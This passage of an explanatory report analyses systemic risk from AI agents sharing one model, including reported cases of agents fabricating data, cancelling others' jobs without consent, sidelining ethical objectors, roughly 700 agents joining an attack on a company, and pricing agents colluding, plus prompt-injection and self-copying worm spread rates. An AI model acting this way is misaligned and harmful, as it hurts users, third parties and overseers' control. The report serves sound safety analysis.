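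Var(average) = (family part)/K + (part common to all)

Suppose a single agent's variance is 100, made up of 40 from its model family, 20 from common circumstances and 40 of its own. A large population on one model would have a variance of 60. Spreading the agents evenly across four families would halve that to 30, but adding more families could never bring it below 20. The halving is worthwhile, but if most of the shared error comes from the same false news story, using different models will do little to prevent it.

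### When one fault reaches the whole fleet

Because averages can hide the worst days, Nagaraj and Lee measure risk with expected shortfall, as banks also do. This is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. They prove that, by this measure, the risk from a shared model has a floor that adding agents cannot lower.

For example, suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. On the worst 1% of days, a fleet of 100 loses about 4% of its agents on average. A fleet of 10,000 loses only about 1.3%, because independent failures average out more in a larger fleet. Now add a 1% chance each day that a fault in the shared model stops every agent. On the worst 1% of days, essentially the whole fleet then fails, whether it has 100 agents or 10 million.

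These numbers are invented, like those in the paper, and Nagaraj and Lee describe matching theirs to real data as the main open problem. Their theorem is valuable because it shows that backup agents on the same model can't lower the floor. Lowering it requires making the fault less likely or having fewer agents depend on the model.

They also argue that monitoring can't lower the floor when the harm is irreversible. This assumes that review can't intercept the harmful action, which seems reasonable for a payment that an agent sends in a second, but less so for a bank transfer that a person must approve.

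Deliberate attacks make a shared model more dangerous. A larger fleet is a more attractive target if finding a flaw takes the same effort however many agents share it, while the reward grows with the number of agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the floor then rises as the fleet grows. An attack can also spread from one agent to the next, which adds to the damage.

Operators have little reason to solve this problem on their own. A company that chooses a slightly worse model to add variety bears the whole loss in quality, while most of the benefit goes to others. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, and Nagaraj and Lee find that companies in such a system invest too little in prevention. Regulators of critical suppliers exist partly for this reason.

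### The case for sharing a provider

Sharing a model is an advantage when the model is right. In the simulated market, identical agents that all read the signal correctly kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did, without needing to coordinate. Replacing some of them with a worse model for variety could have increased the error. In the formula, variety lowers ρ, but a bad enough model raises σ² enough to outweigh this.

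One provider can also repair every agent at once. On November 23, Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after it first reported the errors, and the incident lasted 78 minutes in all. If a fault affected 10,000 agents for that long, they would spend a combined total of about 13,000 hours in a faulty state.

If 10,000 owners each ran their own copy of an open-weight model with the same flaw, each would have to install the fix separately. If half of those still without the fix installed it each week, the agents would run with the flaw for about 2.4 million hours in total, nearly 200 times as many. Some owners might never hear about the fix. Distributed control protects people from a provider's mistakes, but leaves them exposed for longer to mistakes already in the model they downloaded.

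Fast updates also make a provider's own errors more dangerous, because a bad update reaches users as quickly as a good one. The June withdrawal ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Every Fable user got this protection on the day the model returned, but they also got the classifier's errors. It flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sent each blocked request to an older model.

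## How do faults and attacks spread from agent to agent?

Contagion can spread wherever one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so unlike a bad model update, it can reach agents with different owners, operators and providers. How far it spreads depends on how many agents each agent sends output to and how often those agents act on what they receive.

### The routes between agents

Faults and attacks spread most obviously through messages. If one agent wrongly tells another that a delivery has arrived, the second agent may pay the invoice. The false report may be a mistake or the work of an attacker.

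Agents can also pass faults to each other through shared memory, without exchanging any messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a Claude agent to look the list up, and the Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The four agents ran on models from different companies, so using a variety of models didn't prevent the error from spreading.

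Shared tools connect agents that have no other relationship. If thousands of agents look up exchange rates through the same service, a fault in that service reaches all of them. Agents increasingly write such tools themselves. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the share of one common type of agent tool with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

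When agents delegate tasks, faults pass from one step to the next. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrak, in which one agent planned a job, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Operators may not know every route by which data can pass between agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, most of them meant to keep separate runs apart. In one, they sent data between two supposedly separate environments over a default network connection, though another set-up blocked the same kind of transfer.

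### The threshold at R = 1

Epidemiologists predict whether a disease will spread from its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The same calculation works for agents:

R = k × p × s

Here k is the number of other agents an affected agent reaches before someone fixes it, p is the chance that it passes the fault to a given vulnerable agent it reaches, and s is the share of agents that are vulnerable.

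If R is 0.75, the first agent passes the fault to 0.75 others on average, and those pass it to 0.75² more. Counting the first agent, the average total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or four agents. If R is 3, the next three generations contain 3, 9 and 27 agents, and the twelfth would contain more than half a million. Growth slows only when many of the agents reached already have the fault.

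A short equation gives the final size of a large outbreak. Let S be the share of vulnerable agents that eventually catch the fault. Each vulnerable agent then receives R × S successful transmissions on average. If contacts are random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R×S), so:

S = 1 − e^(−R×S)

Nagaraj and Lee use this equation for very large fleets with random connections. When R is 1 or less, the equation's only solution is zero, and any outbreak stays tiny compared with the fleet. When R is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first few agents may by chance not pass the fault on.

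Suppose each affected agent reaches 30 others and passes the fault to one in ten of those that are vulnerable, so k × p = 3. The table shows how the outcome depends on the number of equally common models the agents use, if the fault affects only one model.

| Number of models | Share vulnerable (s) | R | Share of all agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 29% |
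| 3 | 33% | 1 | Close to zero |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | Close to zero |

Going from one model to two cuts the damage by more than two thirds. Half the agents are now immune, and they also protect some of the vulnerable ones, because many transmissions reach agents that can't catch the fault.

### When a fault works on several models

The calculation for four models assumes that the fault never works on the other three. Suppose instead that it works on each of them a fraction t as often as on the first. The average vulnerability is then ¼ + ¾t, and multiplying by 3 gives:

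R = 0.75 + 2.25t

R passes 1 when t is only one ninth, or about 11%.

| Success on the other three models, relative to the first (t) | R | Share of all agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | Close to zero |
| 11% | 1 | Close to zero |
| 25% | 1.31 | 30% |
| 50% | 1.88 | 71% |
| 82.5% | 2.61 | 90% |
| 100% | 3 | 94% |

Measured values of t fall near both ends of this table. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that software had optimised against a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family. The attacks succeeded 48–61% of the time on that model and 22–36% on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That makes t less than about 4% for those two models, low enough for a mixture of providers to stop the outbreak in the example.

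*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), however, reports that persuasion attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. At that rate, using four models would give barely more protection against these attacks than using one.

The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. Nagaraj and Lee note that a technical exploit targets a particular implementation, while a misleading request targets a task that agents on any model may be doing. The starting model also matters. GPT-5 was the hardest model to fool in the persuasion tests, and many attacks that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. The 82.5% figure is therefore a fair guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve, but too high for an attack picked at random.

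*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents on 13 models. Some strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but 95 successful attacks on Qwen worked on none of the closed models. Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

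Faults may spread more easily between different models than between identical ones. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied how an agent's preferences spread when it evaluates other agents' work. The effect was three to five times weaker between agents of one model family than an earlier experiment had found between GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. One pair of different models is very little evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that using a variety of models always helps.

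### How readily agents pass a fault on

Tests of agents working alone can badly underestimate p. Wu and colleagues tested agents on four model configurations in 20 scenarios, including cloud repairs and medical messages. The agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they inherited a half-finished task in which another agent was about to do something harmful, they completed the harmful action in 40–95% of cases. Direct requests for the same action succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often.

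The researchers created the half-finished tasks with a model modified to refuse less, and ran each scenario once per condition. They also measured only one handoff. An agent that completes a harmful task doesn't necessarily pass it on, so these percentages can't be used directly as p.

The number of connections has a more predictable effect. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave a false claim to one of six agents running on grok-4.3. That agent caused an average of 0.67 new errors when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. On average, a third of the neighbours adopted the claim in each case, which matches the prediction of k × p new errors, where k is the number of neighbours and p is the chance that each one adopts the claim.

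This result supports the formula less than it seems to. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the agents followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the false report, so the experiment's design fixed p at one third.

Removing connections reduces R, but agents also use those connections to correct each other. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, it needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. If an error has a 4% chance of spreading along each connection, R is 0.64 and the network is safe from outbreaks. At 8%, R is 1.28, and no network can be both that accurate and safe. Limiting the total number of messages each agent sends would help, because agents with more neighbours would then send fewer messages to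 each, and the extra connections wouldn't raise R.

### Dividing a fleet into segments

Operators can also limit an outbreak by splitting a fleet into isolated groups. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, where R is 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of a fleet split into four equal groups, and 5% of a fleet split into 16. The outbreak still reaches 80% of the group where it starts, but it can't spread to the others.

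The limit holds only if the outbreak starts in one place. That is a reasonable assumption for most accidents, but an attacker who can plant the fault in all 16 segments can still reach the full 80%.

The segments also have to block every route by which faults spread. Suppose a security team certifies a fleet as safe because faults spread through shared passwords and software with an R of 0.8. If agents can also persuade each other to take harmful actions, and this adds 0.4, the total R is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two figures is valid only if an agent persuaded by another then spreads the fault by both routes. If persuasion alone has an R above 1, an outbreak can spread beyond one segment even when each segment has its own passwords and software.

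Network security tools do little to stop one agent from persuading another. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents should be able to distinguish their owner's instructions from text written by another agent, and that a request from another agent should never carry the owner's authority.

### Networks with and without a hub

Many networks of agents have a hub, such as a coordinating agent, a message platform or a popular tool. Suppose 10,000 separately owned agents communicate only through a hub, and a fault has a 10% chance of passing along each connection. If one agent has the fault, there is a 10% chance that it reaches the hub, which then passes it to about 1,000 agents. If a compromised hub sent the fault 30 times, with the same independent chance each time, about 96% of the agents would catch it. Yet the network would seem very safe judging by k × p alone, which is about 0.2 because the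 average number of connections, counting the hub's, is about two.

The hub also makes the outbreak easy to stop, because whoever runs the hub can filter its messages or shut it down. Without a hub, if R is 3, the owners would have to protect two thirds of the agents to bring R down to 1. Reid and colleagues note that no central party can order a shutdown across everyone's agents on the open internet. AI Village's operator banned o3 after months of false information, but the ban applied only on its own platform.

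If agents can catch the same fault again, slow clean-up can leave most of them affected indefinitely. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of a self-copying attack among agents with five contacts each. R ranges from 2.0 for the most resistant model tested to 4.2 for the least resistant. If operators clean 5% of affected agents in each cycle, about 95% of agents stay affected even on the most resistant model. If they clean half, 37–58% stay affected, depending on the model. By the same formula, operators would have to clean more than two thirds per cycle to end the outbreak on the most resistant model. A single operator could plausibly do that, but thousands of separate owners probably couldn't. The projection applies laboratory success rates to a whole population, so it illustrates the risk of slow clean-up but doesn't forecast how many agents would be affected in practice.

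Hubs also affect how easily a minority can change what agents agree on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that repeatedly tried to choose the same word as a neighbour. Once all the agents had settled on a word, the researchers replaced some with stubborn agents that always chose a different one. The table shows the median share of stubborn agents needed to give the new word at least an even chance of taking over.

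| Position of the stubborn agents | Network with large hubs | Network with fairly even connections |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The network with hubs resisted randomly placed agents slightly better, but an attacker who could place agents at the hubs needed less than half as many as in the even network. Choosing between two words is a very simple task, and the simulation used behaviour recorded from four older models, including GPT-4o. Results also varied widely between models and word pairs. The comparison still suggests that a hub improves safety only if its operator protects it much better than ordinary agents.

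### How little field data exist

Most of these numbers come from simulations and small experiments, and real incidents are harder to interpret. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. At least 60 of the attempts were duplicate posts from one account, and the count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

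In OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack on another company. The behavior may have spread partly from agent to agent, but Wu and colleagues caution that the agents could have found their shared message board independently or through common instructions.

Wu and colleagues didn't observe a self-sustaining outbreak in their experiments, and conclude that nobody can calculate R from tests of a single handoff. Measuring it would require records of which agents received a fault, which acted on it, which passed it on and how quickly someone intervened. Operators need fairly precise figures because small errors matter when R is near the threshold of 1. If an operator estimates R at 0.75 but each agent reaches a third more agents than the operator thinks, R is actually 1.

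## Do agents coordinate better under one controller or under many?

Agents have to communicate to divide up work, but faults can spread through every connection between them. When agents share a budget, calendar or server, one has to go first and another may have to go without. A single controller can decide this for all of them, or each owner can send an agent to represent their interests.

Researchers call two different arrangements "centralised". A company can put one agent in charge of a team of its own agents, or a group of people can let one agent act for all of them. Results about company teams don't automatically apply to agents with different owners, because those agents may not share a goal as a company's agents do.

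### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested the effect of separate owners by comparing two arrangements in 77 scenarios. In one, a single agent (the coordinator) received every user's request. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. Nobody gave the agents a common goal. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so control at the provider layer was equally centralised in both arrangements.

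| What the users shared | Scenarios | Measure of success | Coordinator (Claude Opus 5) | Team (Claude Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 25 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a release | 3 | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best feasible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 24 | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
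| A group food order or booking | 25 | One user's particular request honoured | About twice as often as the team | |

In the computing scenarios, between four and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs. One group of four had a budget of 100 million output tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. The researchers explained their deadlines and the consequences of missing them but didn't rank their jobs, so the agents had to work out which ones to drop.

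Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in both arrangements, reaching 12% with teams and 32% with the coordinator. Teams whose agents couldn't message each other reached 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messaging helped teams a lot, but even with it they achieved less than half as much as the coordinator.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Larger teams also started later and used more of the budget on jobs they never finished, and this waste was most closely linked to their low scores.

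Agents could cancel or shrink each other's jobs, and how often they did so without consent varied greatly by model. GPT and Qwen agents did it about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A team may therefore get more done if its agents interfere with each other's jobs, but few people would want an agent that lets a stranger's agent cancel their work.

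Adding a lead agent solved much of the problem and let everyone keep their own agent. The lead had no jobs of its own and either directed the other agents or only advised them. Every version raised the team's score at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

The software scenarios suggest that even a lead isn't always necessary. Left to themselves, teams completed the more valuable change first in only 19–49% of pairs, no better than chance. With a lead, a shared list of priorities and an early decision about which change to drop, they reached 97% of the best feasible value, more than the coordinator did. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the list alone.

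### Better instructions at the clinic

The clinic's calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant rescheduling someone else's routine appointment. There were between 17 and 52 callers, each with their own agent. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, sometimes from different people.

Teams did worst when the facts were scattered in this way. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded with 56.9% of patients and its coordinator with 92.6%. When a single call contained all the facts, the gap fell to four percentage points. But Opus 5's teams still trailed its coordinator by 12 points, so scattered information can't be the whole explanation.

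In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 agents missed, the agent handling the patient had all the information it needed by its last action but didn't act on it. Usually the agents booked the patient on a later day instead of moving other people's routine appointments. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% when their agents couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. The agents that couldn't message each other could still read shared notes about each patient.

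Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent three more instructions: book urgent patients for the same day, act on relevant information from any caller, and make the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the Opus 5 coordinator. The Sonnet 5 team's rate rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the Sonnet 5 coordinator.

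Much of the clinic teams' disadvantage therefore came from how the agents understood their job rather than from having many controllers. The comparison is a little unfair to the coordinator, because 84.3% appears to be its score without the new instructions, which might have helped it too. A clinic can give such instructions to agents it supplies to patients, but if patients bring agents from a dozen companies, the clinic has to get those agents to follow its rules or build the rules into the booking system.

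For group orders, building a rule into the software helped far more than putting one agent in charge. An agent's harness could deliver a message after the agent had already paid. In at least 94% of the completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the special request to the paying agent, but the model had received it by the time of payment in only 47–67%. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs. Putting one agent in charge of payment rescued 47%, about the same as simply running them again (46%). A better harness might have avoided the problem.

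### Nine agents and eight places

Agents can also waste a resource by all making the same reasonable choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine identical agents one job each and a choice of two servers, the first with room for six jobs and the second with room for two. The agents had one last chance before the deadline. A status report listed the first server as down, but a newer record showed that it had just completed a job.

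If *m* agents choose the first server and *b* choose the second, the number of jobs finished is:

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine choose the first server, they finish six jobs and leave the second idle. If seven choose the first and two the second, they finish eight.

Identical agents that choose independently can't reliably divide themselves seven to two, because each has the same chance of picking either server. The best they can do is to pick the first server about 74% of the time. This produces the following results:

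| Agents choosing the first server | Probability | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.7% | 6 |
| 8 | 21.0% | 7 |
| 7 | 29.6% | 8 |
| 6 | 24.2% | 8 |
| 5 | 12.8% | 7 |
| 4 or fewer | 5.7% | 6 or fewer |

The average is 7.40 jobs, and none of the five models tested reached it. Four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every job to the first server and finished about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88. Even a selfish agent would have done better to avoid the crowd. If it joined eight others at the first server, it had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, while the second server would certainly have taken it.

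Ezaki and colleagues improved coordination in two of the models by giving each agent in a group a different number, without explaining what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol averaged 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Both tests used the same set of numbers, so the benefit came from the differences within a group. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not respond to the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna barely did.

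The nine agents couldn't see each other's choices, so their crowding wasn't herding in the usual sense of copying others, though people often call it that. An earlier test in the same study was closer to herding, because its 16 agents could see how many had used each server in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server first, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

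A controller that knew the servers' capacities could finish all eight jobs every time by assigning each one to a server. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing such a controller against an ordinary scheduling program, which might do just as well. Crowding also does no harm when there are only six jobs, or when the agents can try again in another round.

Agents with separate owners won't necessarily crowd together. The nine agents had identical histories and instructions, whereas agents with different owners would usually have different ones, and some of those differences might spread them out. But if the owners' agents run on one model and read the same status report, their behavior may vary less than the owners expect, for the same reason that such agents make correlated errors.

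### Teams that belong to one operator

A company can have a lead agent assign and check the work, or have a group of agents discuss it as equals. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these with a single agent and other arrangements in 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks. Each arrangement had the same token budget.

The table shows how the success rates of two kinds of team differed from a single agent's, on the five task sets with figures for both kinds.

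| Task | Single agent's success rate | Team with a lead | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −42% |

Teams of equals did better than teams with one controller on web research and office work, and less badly on planning. Web research suits teams of equals because several agents can follow different leads at once. Planning how to make an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing the work only adds messages between agents. Most of the differences between the two kinds of team were small compared with the differences between tasks.

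Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately without checking each other's work, compared with 4.4-fold under a lead and 7.8-fold among equals. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. On average, teams whose agents worked separately failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. Teams with a lead failed 54% and teams of equals 52%. Some checking was better than none, but it made little difference whether a lead or a colleague did it.

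The fixed token budget also puts teams at a disadvantage. A team with a lead agent took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, so each member had few tokens left for its own work. A company with plenty of computing power can use more tokens, as OpenAI did when it put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This pattern held up better in statistical checks than any other in the study. The models tested date from 2025, and today's models exceed that level on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, a team of agents would now be worth using in fewer cases.

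### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves at least as well as one agent working alone when a single operator writes every agent's instructions. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, agents wrote a consulting proposal for a client. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits, a scenario the researchers based on a real lender that faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory loans.

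With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business goal better than single agents but behaved less ethically. On a seven-point scale based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude, an AI judge rated the single agent's proposals 2.92 points higher than the team's. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

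The agents' messages suggest two reasons for this. An agent responsible for financial projections focused on those, while an agent working alone had to consider the whole plan. And when some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored them and eventually left those agents off emails.

The effect varies by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and one of the two software tasks, but persisted in the other software task. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap for two GPT models. One of these scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other was bad at following the team's email format, so neither result is strong evidence that GPT teams are safe.

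Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause in the software tasks. In one, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between treating enough sepsis patients and staying within the cost limit.

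One experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. But on a task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's, or even from the same team's behavior on another task.

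Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank by 84%. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

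Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a named safety lead, a programmer allowed to change any part of the system. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on every model in the sepsis task and on four of the five in the news task.

This only partly supports centralisation. The team already had a manager, and telling the programmers to report safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap in the sepsis task. The safety lead was different because one agent had to look at the whole system and could fix any problems it found. In both studies, the agents also had a single operator and a shared goal. When agents belong to thousands of different people, no one can appoint a safety lead for all of them unless they interact on a platform whose owner can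 do so.

### Local knowledge and shared resources

Economists have argued for a century about whether one decision-maker can coordinate a large group. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the planner would lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will accept a substitute and which supplier is about to run late. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some of it goes out of date before it can reach a planner.

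In Hayek's account, prices let people coordinate without collecting all this knowledge in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who can manage with less tin buys less, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that the argument also depends on institutions, including competition and property rights.

The teams in the computing experiment had no such institutions. Agents paid nothing for tokens, and any agent could cancel another's jobs. Their poor results show that separate agents may coordinate badly without rules, but are weak evidence against a market. If the lab had charged for tokens and raised the price until demand fell from 288 million to 100 million, the most valuable jobs would probably have gone ahead without anyone ranking them. But prices favour people who can pay, so an auction would be a bad way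 to allocate urgent appointments at the clinic.

The experiment also gave the coordinator every user's request in full, so the coordinator never faced Hayek's problem of gathering knowledge that is spread across many people. In practice, users who know that a coordinator puts urgent jobs first have a good reason to exaggerate how urgent their own are. A coordinator might still outperform separate agents, but its advantage would probably be smaller.

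Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, set out the trade-off mathematically. They imagine a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. Each café can belong to its manager or to headquarters, and ownership affects how hard everyone works to improve the business. The model uses two quantities:

- λ is how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together. If coordination adds nothing, λ is 1.
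- α is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could still produce without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

Leaving out a part that is the same either way, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when:

λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés never reduces headquarters' incentive to invest, so central ownership is certain to be better whenever this condition holds. If managers could produce a fifth of the value alone, the condition would require coordination to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Below that level, central ownership can still be better, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

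The result changes if the manager alone knows what the neighbourhood likes and can't pass that knowledge on. In this case, which puts Hayek's argument in mathematical form, local ownership is always better because owning the café gives headquarters nothing it can use without the manager.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens that argument in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, as retailers already do with sales records. It also lets headquarters handle much more information. If a company has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes:

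λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination would have to make effort 12 times as valuable if headquarters could follow only ten cafés, but just over 1.2 times as valuable if it could follow all 100.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts that this could happen but thinks the opposite is also possible. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters has hard-to-copy knowledge of its own, about things like marketing and supply chains. If AI gives every café owner those skills, fewer will need to belong to a chain. He also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, so small businesses would get it soon after large ones.

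Both arguments seem sound, and which effect is larger probably depends on the industry. Goldfarb's example of online shops also shows that business decisions can be distributed while infrastructure is centralised. Thousands of independent sellers decide what to stock and what to charge, while a platform such as Shopify provides their payments and logistics. Similarly, 10,000 people could each own an agent that runs on one company's model.

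AI agents might have less local knowledge than shopkeepers do. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), which argues for letting agents trade in markets, notes that agents can use software to share what they learn without loss. If they did, a coordinator could know as much as any of them. But their owners may refuse to share for privacy or competitive reasons, which would keep the knowledge local.

The case for a coordinator is therefore strongest where people compete for a fixed resource, such as a calendar or a server, and can tell the coordinator honestly what they need. The case for separate agents is strongest where users' needs differ, change quickly or are private, and where one agent's choice has little effect on the others.

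### Coordination that nobody asked for

Agents under one controller can also coordinate in ways the controller didn't intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 700 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test, all with the same operator, worked together to attack another company.

Agents with different owners could cooperate to keep prices high at customers' expense, possibly without communicating. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day when they compete and $150 when both charge high prices. A shop that undercuts the other earns $200 a day until its rival responds, and then both go back to $100.

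Suppose one of two competing shops cuts its prices. If its rival takes a month to notice, the first shop gains $1,500, and another month of lower profits cancels that out. If the rival's pricing agent responds within a minute, the gain is about three cents. Neither shop then has much reason to cut its prices, although they never agreed to anything.

In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished a rival's price cuts by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again. In 2024 simulations, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

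Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which began using pricing software around 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and the software was much simpler than today's agents.

Distributing control among more sellers usually makes high prices harder to sustain, because any one seller can gain by cutting its price. This protects buyers less if the sellers all use one company's pricing agent, because that company could raise all their prices with a single update. If the sellers used agents from different companies, no single company could do this, but the agents could still learn on their own to avoid price cuts.

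## Does concentrated control make it easier to seize power?

If AI agents worked for a tax office or an army, one changed instruction could turn much of the state against its citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group take over a government illegally.

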